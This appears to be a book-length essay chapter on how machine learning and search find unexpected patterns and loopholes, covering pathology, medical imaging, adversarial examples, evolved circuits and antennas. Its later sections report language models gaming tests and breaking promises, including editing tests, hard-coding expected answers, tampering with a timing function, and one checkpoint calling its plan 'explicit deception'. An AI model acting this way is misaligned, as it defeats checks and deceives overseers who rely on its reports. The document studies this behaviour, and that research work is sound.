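Scherer wrote that the finding contradicted common sense and prevailing medical thought, but acknowledged that pathologists had suspected the stroma might help alongside the cancer cells. That suspicion was well developed by 2011. Beck and colleagues cite about a decade of research on the stroma's molecular properties, and earlier work linking inflammation and scar-like areas to the course of the disease. Their result contradicted the grading system much more than it did researchers' views. It still fits Scherer's point about convention, since the grading system had left out the stroma for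 about 80 years.

However, people removed the convention of concentrating on the nuclei of cancer cells. Most earlier programs for measuring tumour images did this because experts had selected those features in advance, although the programs did not inherently need them to. C-Path's senior author, Daphne Koller, said in Health Imaging's *Computer analysis aids in predicting breast cancer patient outcomes* that the computer "strips away that bias". It could do so only because the researchers had decided to measure the stroma and had marked examples of it by hand. The computer's contribution was to compare thousands of measurements with survival records, which nobody could do by eye.

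C-Path is also a poor example of unpredictable behaviour. People were surprised by a fact about tumours, but the program's action predictability is close to perfect. It just adds up weighted measurements, so it gives the same score whenever it processes the same image, and anyone with the list of weights can calculate that score in advance.

C-Path's performance on new patients was harder to predict. When the researchers trained the tissue classifier on Dutch images alone, the model no longer separated the Vancouver patients significantly. Results also depended on which part of the tumour the image showed. For 190 Vancouver patients with two usable images, C-Path put both images in the same risk group 69% of the time. Since it rated only about a fifth of these patients as high-risk, two unrelated images would fall in the same group about 66% of the time by chance.

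Later pathology programs have found useful information in both tissues. Some predicted recurrence from how densely immune cells had spread through the tumour. Others did well by automating the traditional counts of dividing cells and tubes, which suggests that those features were useful but incomplete.

*Unbiased identification of novel subclinical imaging biomarkers using unsupervised deep learning* argues that a system trained on labels can find only what experts define beforehand. That is true of what the system predicts, since somebody has to choose what the labels record, but much less true of the evidence it uses to make the prediction. The C-Path researchers had to define 6,642 measurements, whereas a neural network trained directly on the pixels learns its own.

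### Sex and race in medical images

Eye doctors look for disease in photographs of the retina, the layer at the back of the eye. They did not know that these photographs also showed whether a patient was male or female until a network predicted it with an AUC of 0.97. The AUC, or area under the curve, is the chance that a classifier scores a randomly chosen member of the target group higher than a randomly chosen non-member. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

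Photographs of the retina do contain information about a person's sex, but disease can obscure it. Korot, Pontikos and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning*, used a tool that required no programming to build a model with an AUC of 0.93. The model was right for 86.5% of photographs from the database it had trained on, but for only 78.6% of those from a specialist eye hospital. Most of the drop came from patients with disease at the centre of the retina, for whom it was right 69.4% of the time. Munk, Kurmann and colleagues (2021), in *Assessment of patient specific information in the wild on fundus photography*, also found a lower AUC, 0.80, in a varied group of clinic patients.

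In *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method*, Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues (2023) trained a network to tell male from female retinas, then tried to find out what differences it was using. They made images showing which areas affected its answers, and from these they drew up a list of 14 possible differences. Nine held up on 100 new photographs, and five of those held up again on another 400. Male eyes had longer blood vessels with more branches, for example, and a darker area around the optic nerve. Before training, 26 ophthalmologists could tell male from female retinas no better than chance, and no better than a group of non-experts. After the researchers briefly taught them the differences, they did much better.

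Like the grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's moves, these doctors could learn something that a machine had detected first. The differences had always been visible, but nobody had a reason to look for them. It is less certain that the network relied on the same five differences, because the researchers used it to generate ideas, which they then tested on photographs, not on the network.

Nobody has found an equally clear explanation of how networks predict race from X-rays. In *Reading Race*, Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues (2021) trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race from chest X-rays, which radiologists cannot do. The X-rays came from three large collections, and for Black patients the AUC was between 0.96 and 0.98 even when the researchers tested a network on a different collection from the one it had trained on.

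The researchers tested several explanations, and none was enough to account for the networks' performance. Body mass index alone gave an AUC of about 0.55, and the patients' diagnoses gave at most 0.61. Removing the brightest parts of the image, which carry information about bone density, left the networks' AUC at 0.94 or higher. Removing any one-ninth of the image made almost no difference. The networks still did well on images filtered so heavily that the radiologists could not tell they were X-rays.

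Banerjee and colleagues doubted that differences in hospital equipment or procedure could explain all this, because the networks worked across hospitals and, in two collections, all patients went through the same process in the same place. Later work gives external factors like these a larger role. *RadDiff* (2026), which compared X-rays of White and Asian patients, attributes the predictions largely to factors other than biology. *An investigation into the causes of race bias* found that networks analyzing heart scans relied mainly on areas outside the heart, and that cropping the scans tightly around the heart reduced accuracy almost to chance. But scanners and settings cannot be the only source of such information, since Velichkovska, Gjoreski and colleagues (2025) found in *Bias in vital signs?* that models could learn race or ethnicity from vital signs alone. Networks may well use different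 cues in different collections.

A network can learn information about a patient's race even when it isn't trained to predict race. Banerjee and colleagues took a network trained to detect disease, replaced its final layer, and trained only the new layer to predict race. The resulting network reached an AUC of 0.86 for Black patients. This shows that the original network contained information about race, but not that it used that information in diagnosis. If it did, and misdiagnosed Black patients as a result, a radiologist looking at the same X-rays could not tell why. A hospital could still discover the harm by comparing error rates between groups, without knowing what in the X-rays indicated race.

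The 2021 study suggested that technical methods were unlikely to remove the information. But in *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness*, Sutariya and Petersen (2026) found that simply cropping X-rays to a box around the lungs reduced the networks' reliance on race without making their diagnoses worse.

### Patterns too faint for people to see

Ophthalmologists could learn the retinal differences, but some predictive patterns seem to be beyond human perception. The evidence comes from *adversarial examples*, inputs altered very slightly so that a classifier gets them wrong. An altered photograph of a dog may still look exactly like a dog to a person, while the classifier labels it a cat. Researchers had often treated these errors as a malfunction caused by quirks of the training data or the network.

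Ilyas and colleagues tested another explanation, that the alteration adds a pattern that really distinguishes cats from dogs. They took an ordinary set of training images and picked a new label for each at random. They then changed each image's pixels, by amounts people can hardly see, until a trained classifier gave the image its new label. An altered dog, for example, went into the new training set as a "cat". Nearly all the labels in this set look wrong to people.

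A new classifier trained on the altered set correctly classified 63.3% of unaltered photographs from CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten categories, where guessing would give 10%. A classifier trained on the original images got 95.3%. The new classifier had learned to recognise real cats from pictures that looked to people like dogs and trucks.

One objection is that the alterations might have added faint traces of features people can see, such as a cat's ear. Another researcher, Gabriel Goh, found that this could account for a small part of the accuracy. A second version of the experiment makes it an unlikely explanation for the rest. The researchers gave all the images in a category the same wrong label, so that every dog became a "cat", for instance. The features people could see now pointed to the wrong answer, so a classifier that relied on them would do worse than guessing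 on real photographs. The newly trained classifier still got 43.7% of them right.

Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that another researcher had constructed some adversarial examples that carry no useful pattern. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) attributes adversarial examples to superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has units to keep them apart. These alternatives concern why networks are easy to fool, and do not refute the finding that images contain predictive patterns that people cannot see.

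This is probably the best support for Scherer's general idea in this area, and it has little to do with computing power or freedom from habit. People could not have considered these patterns at all. Even so, a person may have some idea of what a machine will answer without being able to see the pattern behind it. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) describes an experiment in which people saw adversarial images and guessed which label a computer would give. They scored well above chance on most of the images.

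### Patterns that hold only in the training data

The faint patterns in these experiments also worked on new photographs, but other patterns work only where the developers collected their data. Researchers call reliance on such patterns *shortcut learning*. According to *AI pitfalls and what not to do*, models for predicting pneumonia learned to recognise where an X-ray came from. If one hospital has many more pneumonia patients than another, a model can often predict the diagnosis by identifying the hospital, but this doesn't work at a third hospital. Some models for COVID-19 had the same fault.

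*Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) lists other known cues, including surgeons' pen marks in photographs of skin and chest drains in X-rays. A chest drain is a tube that doctors insert to treat a collapsed lung. A network trained to detect collapsed lungs can score well by detecting drains, but it may then miss untreated patients, who most need help. As in specification gaming, which a later section covers, the network scores well in a way that its developers did not intend.

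These failures are surprising for a different reason from the one Scherer gives. A person can see a drain and knows that it was inserted because of the diagnosis. The network had only the images and labels, in which the drain and the disease went together, so it had no information that would have ruled out the shortcut.

Shortcuts also explain how two models can be equally accurate in testing and behave differently afterwards. Suppose a model adds up two features with positive weights *a* and *b*, where the first detects the disease and the second detects the drain. In the training data both always equal the label *y*, so the total is

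*a* × *y* + *b* × *y* = (*a* + *b*) × *y*,

which has the right sign for any choice of weights. Every such model scores 100%. On new patients whose drains point the wrong way, the total becomes (*a* − *b*) × *y*. Models with *a* larger than *b* are still always right, and models with *b* larger than *a* are always wrong. Nothing in the original test could have told them apart.

Real data are less extreme, but the problem is the same. The starting weights, the order of the examples or the design of the network can determine which of many equally accurate rules a model learns. Even on the original test, two models that are each right 90% of the time on a yes-or-no question may disagree on as many as 20% of cases, if their mistakes fall on different cases. An accuracy figure therefore predicts results well only for cases like those in the test. Developers can narrow the choice by testing on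 data from elsewhere, or by training models to withstand small alterations to their inputs. Ilyas and colleagues describe a case in which many classifiers are perfectly accurate. Ordinary training finds one that is easy to fool, while training against alterations finds an accurate one that is hard to fool.

### Whether networks come to represent things as people do

If large networks organised the world much as people do, their mistakes and discoveries might be easier to anticipate. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argue that networks are at least becoming more like one another. A network turns each input into a long list of numbers, called a *representation*, and inputs with similar lists count as close together. The researchers found that as models trained on images and models trained on text get larger, things that are close together in one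 kind of model are more often close together in the other. They suggest that the networks are all approaching a shared statistical model of reality, which they compare to Plato's ideal forms.

In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) found that part of this convergence came from how researchers had measured it. Some similarity scores rise when the lists of numbers get longer, even for unrelated networks. Researchers also often compare every layer of one network with every layer of another and report the best match. Larger networks have more layers to compare, so a good match by luck is more likely. Gröger and colleagues corrected for both effects by shuffling the inputs, so that a picture of a dog might be paired with a sentence about a bridge, and measuring how high the scores still went.

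After this correction, the convergence in overall structure largely disappeared. The networks still agreed significantly more than chance would predict about which items were near neighbours, but not about how far apart they were. Researchers measure agreement about neighbours by finding the *k* closest items to each item in each network and counting how many appear on both lists. For unrelated networks the expected overlap is *k*/(*n* − 1), where *n* is the number of items, so with 10 neighbours and 1,001 items it is 1%.

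Some philosophical critics doubt that agreement between networks, even when it is real, is enough to support the hypothesis. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that correlations cannot settle what a representation is about. The shortcut cases illustrate this problem. If pneumonia and one hospital always appear together in the data, two networks may agree closely about every X-ray even though neither distinguishes the disease from the hospital.

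Networks may also resemble one another in some ways that they do not resemble people. Ilyas and colleagues observed that an alteration designed to fool one network often fools others with different designs, and attributed this to the networks having learned the same faint patterns.

Huh and colleagues mention similarity between networks and brains only briefly, as further support for their idea. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) uses it to test that idea. If networks and brains both approach the same representation of the world, changes that are supposed to bring networks closer to it, such as greater size, should also make them match people's brain activity more closely.

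Even if a network's answers closely matched people's, its mistakes would not be easy to anticipate. A person and a classifier can agree about nearly every ordinary photograph while relying on different evidence. The difference may show only when someone alters a photograph of a dog and the classifier calls it a cat, while the person still sees a dog.

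## Meeting the stated objective in unplanned ways

The score that guides a search rarely covers everything its author wants. Someone who asks for the cheapest bridge across a river does not add that it must still be standing next year, because any builder would assume so. A search program uses only the score, so if the score does not measure strength, the program will return the cheapest bridge even if it would collapse within a month.

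Researchers use the term *specification gaming* for scoring well on the stated objective in a way its author did not intend. In reinforcement learning, they call it *reward hacking*. It resembles shortcut learning, except that the score, rather than the training data, fails to capture what the author intended. Scherer focuses mainly on preconceptions that mislead people, but in many of the cases below, people had a correct preconception that the machine lacked.

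### Why a wider search selects for error

For any candidate *x*, we can write

stated score(*x*) = true value(*x*) + error(*x*),

where the error is whatever the score counts wrongly. Choosing the highest score favours candidates with a high true value, but it also favours candidates with a large error.

If true values and errors are independent and both follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 point, then on average half of the winner's lead over a typical candidate is error. The best-scoring of 10 candidates leads by about 2.2 points, of which 1.1 are real, while the best-scoring of 1,000 leads by about 4.6, of which 2.3 are real. The wider search finds a better candidate, but that candidate's score overstates its true value by more.

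Loopholes are worse, because they are rare and the error is huge. Suppose that one candidate in 1,000 is worthless but scores 100 through some oversight in the scoring. All the others have true values spread evenly from 0 to 10 and score exactly what they are worth. With *n* candidates, the average true value of the winner is

10 × *n*/(*n* + 1) × 0.999ⁿ.

The first part is the value of the best honest candidate, and the last is the chance that the pool contains no loophole.

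| Candidates compared | Chance that a loophole wins | Average true value of the winner |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 9.0 |
| 31 | 3% | 9.4 |
| 100 | 10% | 9.0 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 3.7 |
| 10,000 | over 99.99% | almost 0 |

Past about 31 candidates, more searching makes the result worse. A satisficer who takes the first candidate scoring above 9 does better than most of these searches. Only about one in 100 candidates above 9 is a loophole, so the satisficer averages 9.4 however long the list is. Stopping early only saved work in the earlier example of the 1,000 options, but when the score has loopholes, it also makes the person less likely to choose one.

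### Cases from digital evolution

An evolutionary algorithm keeps a population of candidate designs, scores each one, and fills the next generation with slightly altered copies of the best. In *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018) collected first-hand accounts of such programs surprising the people who ran them. They chose 32 anecdotes from 90 submissions, so the collection can't be used to estimate how often such surprises happen, but it shows what kinds occur.

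In 1994, Karl Sims tried to breed simulated creatures, built from blocks, that could travel over land. The score was a creature's average speed over ten simulated seconds. Sims hoped for legs or a snake-like crawl, but the creatures became tall and stiff and fell over, some adding a somersault to travel further. Peter Krcah later tried to breed creatures that jumped. The score was the greatest height of the creature's centre of gravity, and some runs produced towers that never moved. Krcah then scored how far the block that started lowest rose from the ground. The resulting creatures had a heavy head on a long pole. They kicked off and tipped over head first, so that the foot swung high into the air, and scored nearly ten times as well as creatures that really jumped.

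Programs that repair other programs have found similar loopholes. One of them, GenProg, had to fix a sorting program, and the test checked whether the numbers in the output were in order. GenProg made the program return an empty list, which contains nothing out of order. Another experiment scored programs by how closely their output matched stored files. One program deleted the files, and the test then gave every program a perfect score.

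Charles Ofria's experiment is more troubling, because the loophole concerned testing itself. Ofria wanted to stop small programs from getting faster at copying themselves. The system measured each mutant's copying speed in a separate test and deleted the mutant if it was faster than its parent. Speeds rose anyway, because the test always supplied the same inputs and the surviving programs stopped copying when they received them. Ofria then gave the test the same random inputs as the normal environment. This helped, but programs now survived by using their speed-up only some of the time. One that used it half the time had a 50% chance of passing the test. Ofria finally solved the problem by tracking copying speeds in the main population. The programs could not represent a test or an intention to deceive, but selection still made them behave differently under test than elsewhere.

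Sometimes the error lies in the simulator. In 1997, Robert Feldt used evolution to design software for braking aircraft on a carrier's deck. Near-perfect solutions appeared suspiciously fast. They applied so much force that the number was too large for the computer to store and rolled over to zero, which the simulator registered as no stress on the aircraft or the pilot.

One lens design in the collection met every formal requirement without exploiting a bug and performed twice as well as designs that earlier work had identified as probably optimal, but one of its lenses was more than 20 metres thick. Lehman and colleagues observe that scores often leave out what experts know implicitly, because some solutions are so ridiculous that nobody thinks to exclude them. Scherer makes a similar point, that programs consider options people never do, but in this case people had overlooked the option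 because it was useless.

A search that lacks people's assumptions can also find a valid solution. Antoine Cully and colleagues wanted a six-legged robot that could keep walking after damage, so they searched for the fastest gait for every combination of how much of the time each foot touched the ground. They assumed the robot could not walk without any of its feet touching the ground, but the program found a gait in which it flipped onto its back and walked on its elbows. The search procedure could not distinguish this from a creature that scores well by falling over, so people had to look at the result and decide whether it was what they wanted.

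### Circuits that used their surroundings

Most of these designs existed only in simulation, where a candidate can use only what the programmers put in. Thompson (1996), in *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics*, tested every candidate on a real chip. The chip was a field-programmable gate array, which is a grid of small cells. A user can change the cells' functions and connections by loading a string of bits. Thompson used a corner of 10 by 10 cells, and 1,800 bits specified its full configuration.

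The task was to tell a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone, ideally by holding the output at 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. This would be easy with a clock, but Thompson did not provide one. Each cell reacts within a few nanoseconds, while one cycle of the tones lasts 0.1 or 1 millisecond, and many people thought the task was impossible. The score was the difference between the average output voltages for the two tones. Because of small measurement effects, circuits that just connected the input to the output scored above zero, and evolution got stuck on them until Thompson adjusted the formula to give them zero.

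After about 4,100 generations of 50 circuits each, the best circuit's output looked perfect on Thompson's oscilloscope. Only 32 of the 100 cells contributed. Some of those had no connected path to the output, yet fixing them at a constant value made the circuit worse. Thompson suggested that they affected their neighbours through the power supply wiring or electromagnetic coupling. The chip's makers intended its cells to act as logic gates, with outputs of 0 or 1, but the score depended only on the circuit's final output, so evolution could use any physical property of the silicon that helped.

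This made the circuit dependent on temperature and its position on the chip. It worked across the 10°C range the chip had gone through during the experiment. But the output began to flicker for one of the tones when Thompson heated the chip to 43°C with a light bulb, and for the other when he cooled it by opening the laboratory windows. When he loaded the best circuit into a different corner of the same chip, its score fell by about 7%. Another circuit from the final population was almost perfect there, and 100 more generations of evolution restored perfect performance.

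Unlike C-Path's list of weights, a complete wiring diagram of Thompson's circuit would not be enough to predict its output, because the diagram leaves out some of the effects the circuit relies on. The circuit can also produce a different output for the same tone on a warmer day.

Bird and Layzell, in *The Evolved Radio*, describe a stranger result from a board with ten transistors. They wanted to evolve 25 kHz oscillators, circuits that produce a steady signal at that frequency. A network of transistors hardly ever oscillates by chance, so early trials that rewarded only oscillation gave evolution nothing to build on. Layzell therefore also rewarded the strength of the output, even if it was just noise. Ten of the 20 runs then produced oscillators within 1% of the target frequency.

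Some other circuits did not oscillate stably but scored well because they amplified radio signals from nearby computers, which were steady enough during the 2 milliseconds of sampling. The tracks on the printed circuit board served as an aerial. Other circuits worked only while an oscilloscope was attached, and some stopped when someone unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby bench.

Layzell knew that the score rewarded noise but used it because the stricter score had failed. A more accurate objective is not always better, because the search has no direction to follow if every early candidate scores zero. Even so, knowing about the flaw was not enough to predict that the search would produce a radio.

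### Antennas, chips and detectors

NASA used the same kind of search to design an antenna for Space Technology 5, a mission of three small satellites launched in March 2006. Linden, Hornby and colleagues let the program place and bend wires, and simulated each antenna's performance. The score was the product of penalties for too weak a signal in the required directions, uneven coverage, and too much power reflected back to the transmitter. The last penalty weakened once an antenna met the requirement and disappeared a little beyond it, so the program could satisfice on reflected power instead of minimizing it.

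A contractor had already designed a conventional antenna for the mission. On a mock-up of the satellite, which carries two antennas, two of the contractor's antennas reached 38% efficiency, one of each kind reached 80%, and two evolved antennas reached 93%. The evolved design took about three person-months, against five for the conventional one. When the mission's orbit changed, the team altered the score and had a new design within a month. However, the abstract of *Human-competitive evolved antennas* calls the evolved antennas only "comparable in performance" to the contractor's, so the large gap in efficiency may depend on the measure. The evolved antenna met its requirements in a test chamber and flew, and nobody needed to explain its odd, bent-wire shape to predict that it would work.

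People had also narrowed the search by choosing the type of antenna. For the second version, they ruled out branching wires because the first had been difficult to build accurately. The original objective had not included ease of construction, which became a requirement only after someone tried to build the antenna.

In 2024, engineers at Princeton University and their collaborators used a neural network to predict how patterns of metal on a wireless chip would behave, and searched for patterns with the required properties. The layouts look almost random, unlike the regular shapes engineers usually draw.

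Physicists have explained more of what one such search found. *Digital Discovery of interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors* (Krenn, Drori and Adhikari, 2023) describes a search for better detectors of gravitational waves, the tiny distortions of space from violent events such as black hole collisions. The existing LIGO detectors compare laser light that has travelled along two perpendicular arms, each 4 km long. The researchers simulated a grid of lasers, mirrors and beam splitters, with up to 187 adjustable numbers in its smallest version. By adjusting these numbers, the program could also change the layout, because making a mirror fully transparent removes it from the design.

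The researchers compared the designs with Voyager, a planned successor to the current detectors. They optimised Voyager's settings for each type of signal, so any remaining advantage had to come from the layout. The search took about 1.5 million hours of processor time and found around 50 designs that beat this baseline. Sensitivity improved by a factor of up to 4.2 for a general-purpose detector and up to 5.3 for one aimed at the aftermath of neutron-star mergers. The average improvement for the second was a factor of 4.1. A detector that can pick up signals from 4.1 times as far away covers about 69 times the volume of space, so it should observe about 69 times as many events.

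This search found loopholes too. The program scored each design at 100 frequencies. With fewer, it produced designs that were extremely sensitive at exactly the tested frequencies and nowhere else. The main comparisons also left out thermal noise, the random motion of atoms in the mirrors' coatings. When the researchers calculated it for their simplified designs, those with very short light paths had far too much, so they reran the optimisation with a minimum length of 5 metres instead of 10 centimetres. The reported gains are for simulated detectors, and a real one would face further conditions that the score does not yet include.

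To understand the designs, Krenn and colleagues removed the parts that made little difference and examined what was left. Most of the designs they studied fed laser light into the arms from the sides, which looks unusual but resembles a known type of instrument. In the supernova design, the pressure of the light moves mirrors weighing only 10 grams, which amplifies the signal about a thousandfold while adding little noise. They recognised this as a more general form of an effect that physicists had already used in LIGO-type designs. They found the neutron-star design the least intuitive of the three they present, and settled for a simpler version that they could explain but that had half the sensitivity.

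### Why people design in separate parts

Thompson offers an explanation for why these designs differ from human ones. To design his circuit on paper, an engineer would have to solve equations covering every piece of metal and silicon at once, which nobody can do. Engineers therefore divide a system into parts they can understand, restrict how the parts affect each other, and combine them into larger parts whose interactions are also restricted. A search that scores only the behaviour of the whole system does not require these steps. The explanation resembles Griffiths's account of why people set subgoals.

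Thompson's circuit has no obvious modules, which he says is unsurprising because nothing in the way he encoded the circuits favoured them. He also thinks a human designer would have needed much more silicon for the same job, but he built no human design for comparison and concedes that a genius might prove him wrong.

Even a designer with unlimited intelligence would probably want some separate parts. A faulty module is easier to find and replace, and a module that works independently of its surroundings is more likely to work somewhere else. When Bird and Layzell replaced the transistors in an evolved oscillator with nominally identical ones, its frequency changed by as much as 30%. Conventional engineering keeps parts separate to prevent such side effects. Thompson proposed scoring each circuit on about ten chips at different temperatures, so that the objective would include some of the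 robustness that conventional design provides.

Human cognitive limits therefore probably explain only part of the preference for modules. Machine search sometimes produces modules too. The program assembled its detector designs from ordinary mirrors and beam splitters, and the physicists could pick out filters and amplifiers in them. Recognisable parts make prediction much easier, because each part's behaviour gives some indication of what the whole will do.

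### Language models that cheat on tests

An evolutionary algorithm has no information about its author's intention beyond the score. A language model is trained on a great deal of text about what people want from bridges, sorting programs and software tests. It can often explain what a request means, but it may still pass the test without doing what was asked.

Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) report in *ImpossibleBench* that the evaluation organisation METR found increasingly sophisticated cheating by models such as OpenAI's o3 in 2025. To fool the scoring system, one model tampered with the function that reports the time. To measure such behaviour, Zhong and colleagues took programming tasks from two existing collections and changed the tests so that they contradicted the written instructions. For example, the instructions might ask for a function that recognises prime numbers, while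 a test requires the function to classify 7 as not prime. The researchers told the models to follow the instructions, and to stop and explain if the tests were wrong. A correct program fails such a test, so any model that passes has cheated.

On tasks from real software projects, OpenAI's GPT-5 cheated 76% of the time when one expected value in the tests was wrong, and 54% of the time when two tests contradicted each other. On short, self-contained problems with one wrong value, it cheated only 2.9% of the time. Some models edited the tests despite an explicit ban. Others wrote code that detected the test and returned the expected answer, or created an object that counted as equal to anything. One method counted how often the test called a function, so that the function could return two different results for the same input.

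The wording of the prompt greatly affected how often models cheated. On short problems with contradictory tests, GPT-5 cheated in 92% of cases under a loose prompt and 1% under a strict one that told it to stop and report flawed tests. Under the strict prompt, o3 still cheated in 33% of cases. On the larger software tasks, giving models a way to hand the problem to a person reduced GPT-5's cheating rate from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, but had much less effect on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1.

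These results suggest at least two reasons for the cheating. A programmer told only to implement a function might reasonably assume that the tests show what the client wants, and a model that stops cheating after a clearer instruction may have assumed the same. Misunderstanding the task is a much weaker explanation for the 54%, because those prompts already said what to do about flawed tests. The effect of the option to ask for help suggests that some models cheated partly because they had no other way to finish.

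Other tests found that models cheated despite clear instructions not to. *Quickly assessing reward hacking like behavior in LLMs* compared five models on scenarios adapted from earlier studies and found that o3 gamed the task most, often after being told not to. Futurism's *Rogue's Gallery* describes a METR study in which an Anthropic agent exploited a loophole although the programmer had told it not to cheat or use workarounds. OpenAI has also reported incidents in which its own agents took unauthorised actions.

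### Whether a model follows its grader or its developers

A model that understands an instruction and breaks it may have learned to aim for whatever earns reward from the grader, the automated process that scores its outputs in training. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls this reward-seeking. It is hard to detect because a reward-seeking model behaves the same as one that tries to do what its developers want whenever the grader rewards that behavior.

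The researchers therefore made the two disagree. They trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. For one copy, the documents said that the grader preferred one style of code and the company's leadership preferred the opposite style. For the other copy, they swapped the preferences. If *R* is the share of programs written in the first style, the measure of reward-seeking is

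*R*(grader prefers it, leadership opposes it) − *R*(grader opposes it, leadership prefers it).

A positive result means the model sides with the grader. For most comparisons, the researchers converted the shares to log-odds so that changes near 0% or 100% would still be visible. They planted the beliefs through training because a model that reads about a grader's preference in its prompt may recognise that it is being tested and adjust its behaviour.

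They applied the method to four versions of o3, saved at different stages of a reinforcement learning run without safety training. Across 14 coding tests, later versions favored the grader more over users, leadership and even European law. The results changed comparatively little when the conflict did not involve the grader.

In another experiment, on honesty, a model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but could complete the task only by using it. The late version broke its promise 87% of the time when the documents said that the grader rewarded finishing the task and leadership wanted honesty. When the documents said the reverse, it broke the promise 9% of the time. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%. In one transcript, which the researchers picked as an illustration, the late version noted that leadership treated broken commitments as failures,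 called its plan "explicit deception", and carried it out.

The method also worked on models whose tendencies were already known. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained two models that cheated on programming tests. One shifted towards the grader's preferred style by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model. The other shifted by 15 points, compared with 2.

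The evidence for growth during training comes from a single run of one model family, mostly on short programming tasks. The versions tested were not the o3 that OpenAI released. The invented documents may also have changed the models in unintended ways. On the early version, both sets of documents reduced promise-breaking, perhaps because they often mentioned honesty. Højmark and colleagues add that if researchers find no reward-seeking in a new model, it might only mean that the documents did not work.

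The honesty figures also show how much predicting a model's behavior depends on knowing what it is aiming for. With equal numbers of cases from both conditions, an observer who always predicts that the model will do what its grader wants would be right 89% of the time about the late version and 58% of the time about the early one. An observer who predicts that it will do what leadership wants would be right only 11% of the time about the late version. Reinforcement learning made the model easier to predict for someone who knew its beliefs about the grader, but harder for someone who trusted it to follow its developers. The researchers knew those beliefs in this experiment because they had planted them.

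## Systems trained on human writing

Language models start from human writing, whereas a chess program that learns by self-play uses no human opinions about chess. Language models are therefore a harder test of Scherer's premise that machines do not need human preconceptions. Many of their habits are human ones. Others are new, and some of those seem to come from the training that makes the models more useful.

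### How predicting text passes on human habits

In training, a language model receives a penalty of −log *q* for each token, where *q* is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. Suppose that a share *p* of the people who write about some puzzle make the same mistake, and that the model gives the mistake a probability of *q*. The average penalty is

−[*p* log *q* + (1 − *p*) log(1 − *q*)],

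which is smallest when *q* = *p*. If 30% of writers get the puzzle wrong, the best predictor also gets it wrong 30% of the time. A model that always gave the right answer would score worse, however easily it could work it out. As Dentella, Marelli and Rinaldi (2026), in *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers*, explain, models tend to reproduce the patterns of word use that are most frequent in their training data.

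Many researchers treat a P value just under 0.05 as a discovery and one just over it as nothing, although the two provide almost the same evidence. *Artificial intelligence and dichotomania* found that ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude do this too, at both the 0.05 and 0.10 thresholds. The models presumably learned this convention from human writing, since treating 0.049 and 0.051 alike would take no extra computing power.

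Developers then fine-tune the model by training it further on examples of requests and good replies, and usually also on people's ratings of its answers. *Instructed to Bias* (2023) found biases in fine-tuned models that were weaker or absent before fine-tuning. To trace where such biases come from, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, fine-tuned two models, OLMo and T5, each on its own examples and on the other's. They did this three times with different random settings and measured 32 biases. The models' patterns of bias depended more on the starting model than on the fine-tuning examples.

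These biases may not be visible until a model is fine-tuned. On one test of whether a model judges an argument by how believable its conclusion is, scored from −1 to 1, T5 went from −0.03 before fine-tuning to 0.50 afterwards, and OLMo went from 0.04 to −0.32. The original training on human text seems to determine how a model will respond to fine-tuning, which then brings the bias out.

### Giving models the classic tests

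Psychologists test for *anchoring* by mentioning an irrelevant number before asking for an estimate. People's estimates move towards the number. A version for language models asks a manager whether to allocate more than 74% of a budget to some purpose, then asks what share to allocate.

Kraishan (2026), in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, gave seven models 30 scenarios covering six biases. The scenarios came from a much larger set that Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, had built to test 30 biases. Each scenario had a neutral version and one with the manipulation, and the models answered each version ten times by choosing from *n* numbered options. The score for a scenario is

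*s* = *k* × (average choice with the manipulation − average choice without it) / (*n* − 1),

where *k* is 1 or −1, so that a positive score always means a shift in the direction people shift.

| Bias | What people tend to do | Models' average score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | Move estimates towards a number they have just seen | +0.16 | +0.11 to +0.22 |
| Framing | Choose differently when the same outcome sounds like a gain or a loss | −0.34 | −0.40 to −0.25 |
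| Loss aversion | Give losses more weight than equal gains | −0.59 | −0.91 to +0.03 |
| Confirmation | Favour evidence for what they already believe | −0.14 | −0.25 to −0.04 |
| Escalation | Put more into a failing project because of what it has cost | −0.07 | −0.12 to −0.03 |
| Availability | Overrate the likelihood of what comes easily to mind | −0.04 | −0.07 to +0.01 |

Only anchoring went in the human direction, and it did so in all seven models. The effect was large, with an average score of 1.89 times the standard deviation. Framing reliably went the other way. The remaining results are less certain because there were only five scenarios for each bias, although all seven models leaned away from the human direction on loss aversion, confirmation and escalation.

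The models' reversed bias still counts as a bias, because their answers changed with wording that should not matter. Kraishan suggests that developers may have trained models so heavily towards rational-sounding answers that the models overcorrected. If so, someone who predicts a model's choice by imagining what a person would choose will sometimes be wrong because the model has different preconceptions, not because it has none.

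Other experiments found that models respond to framing as people do. *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* (2026) found that models chose a safe option more often when the text described lives saved than when it described the same outcome as lives lost. Letting the models read up to four cards of extra information narrowed this gap for most of them, but the gap fell below 10 percentage points in only 2 of 18 combinations of model and number of cards. Two models kept gaps of 28 to 66 points.

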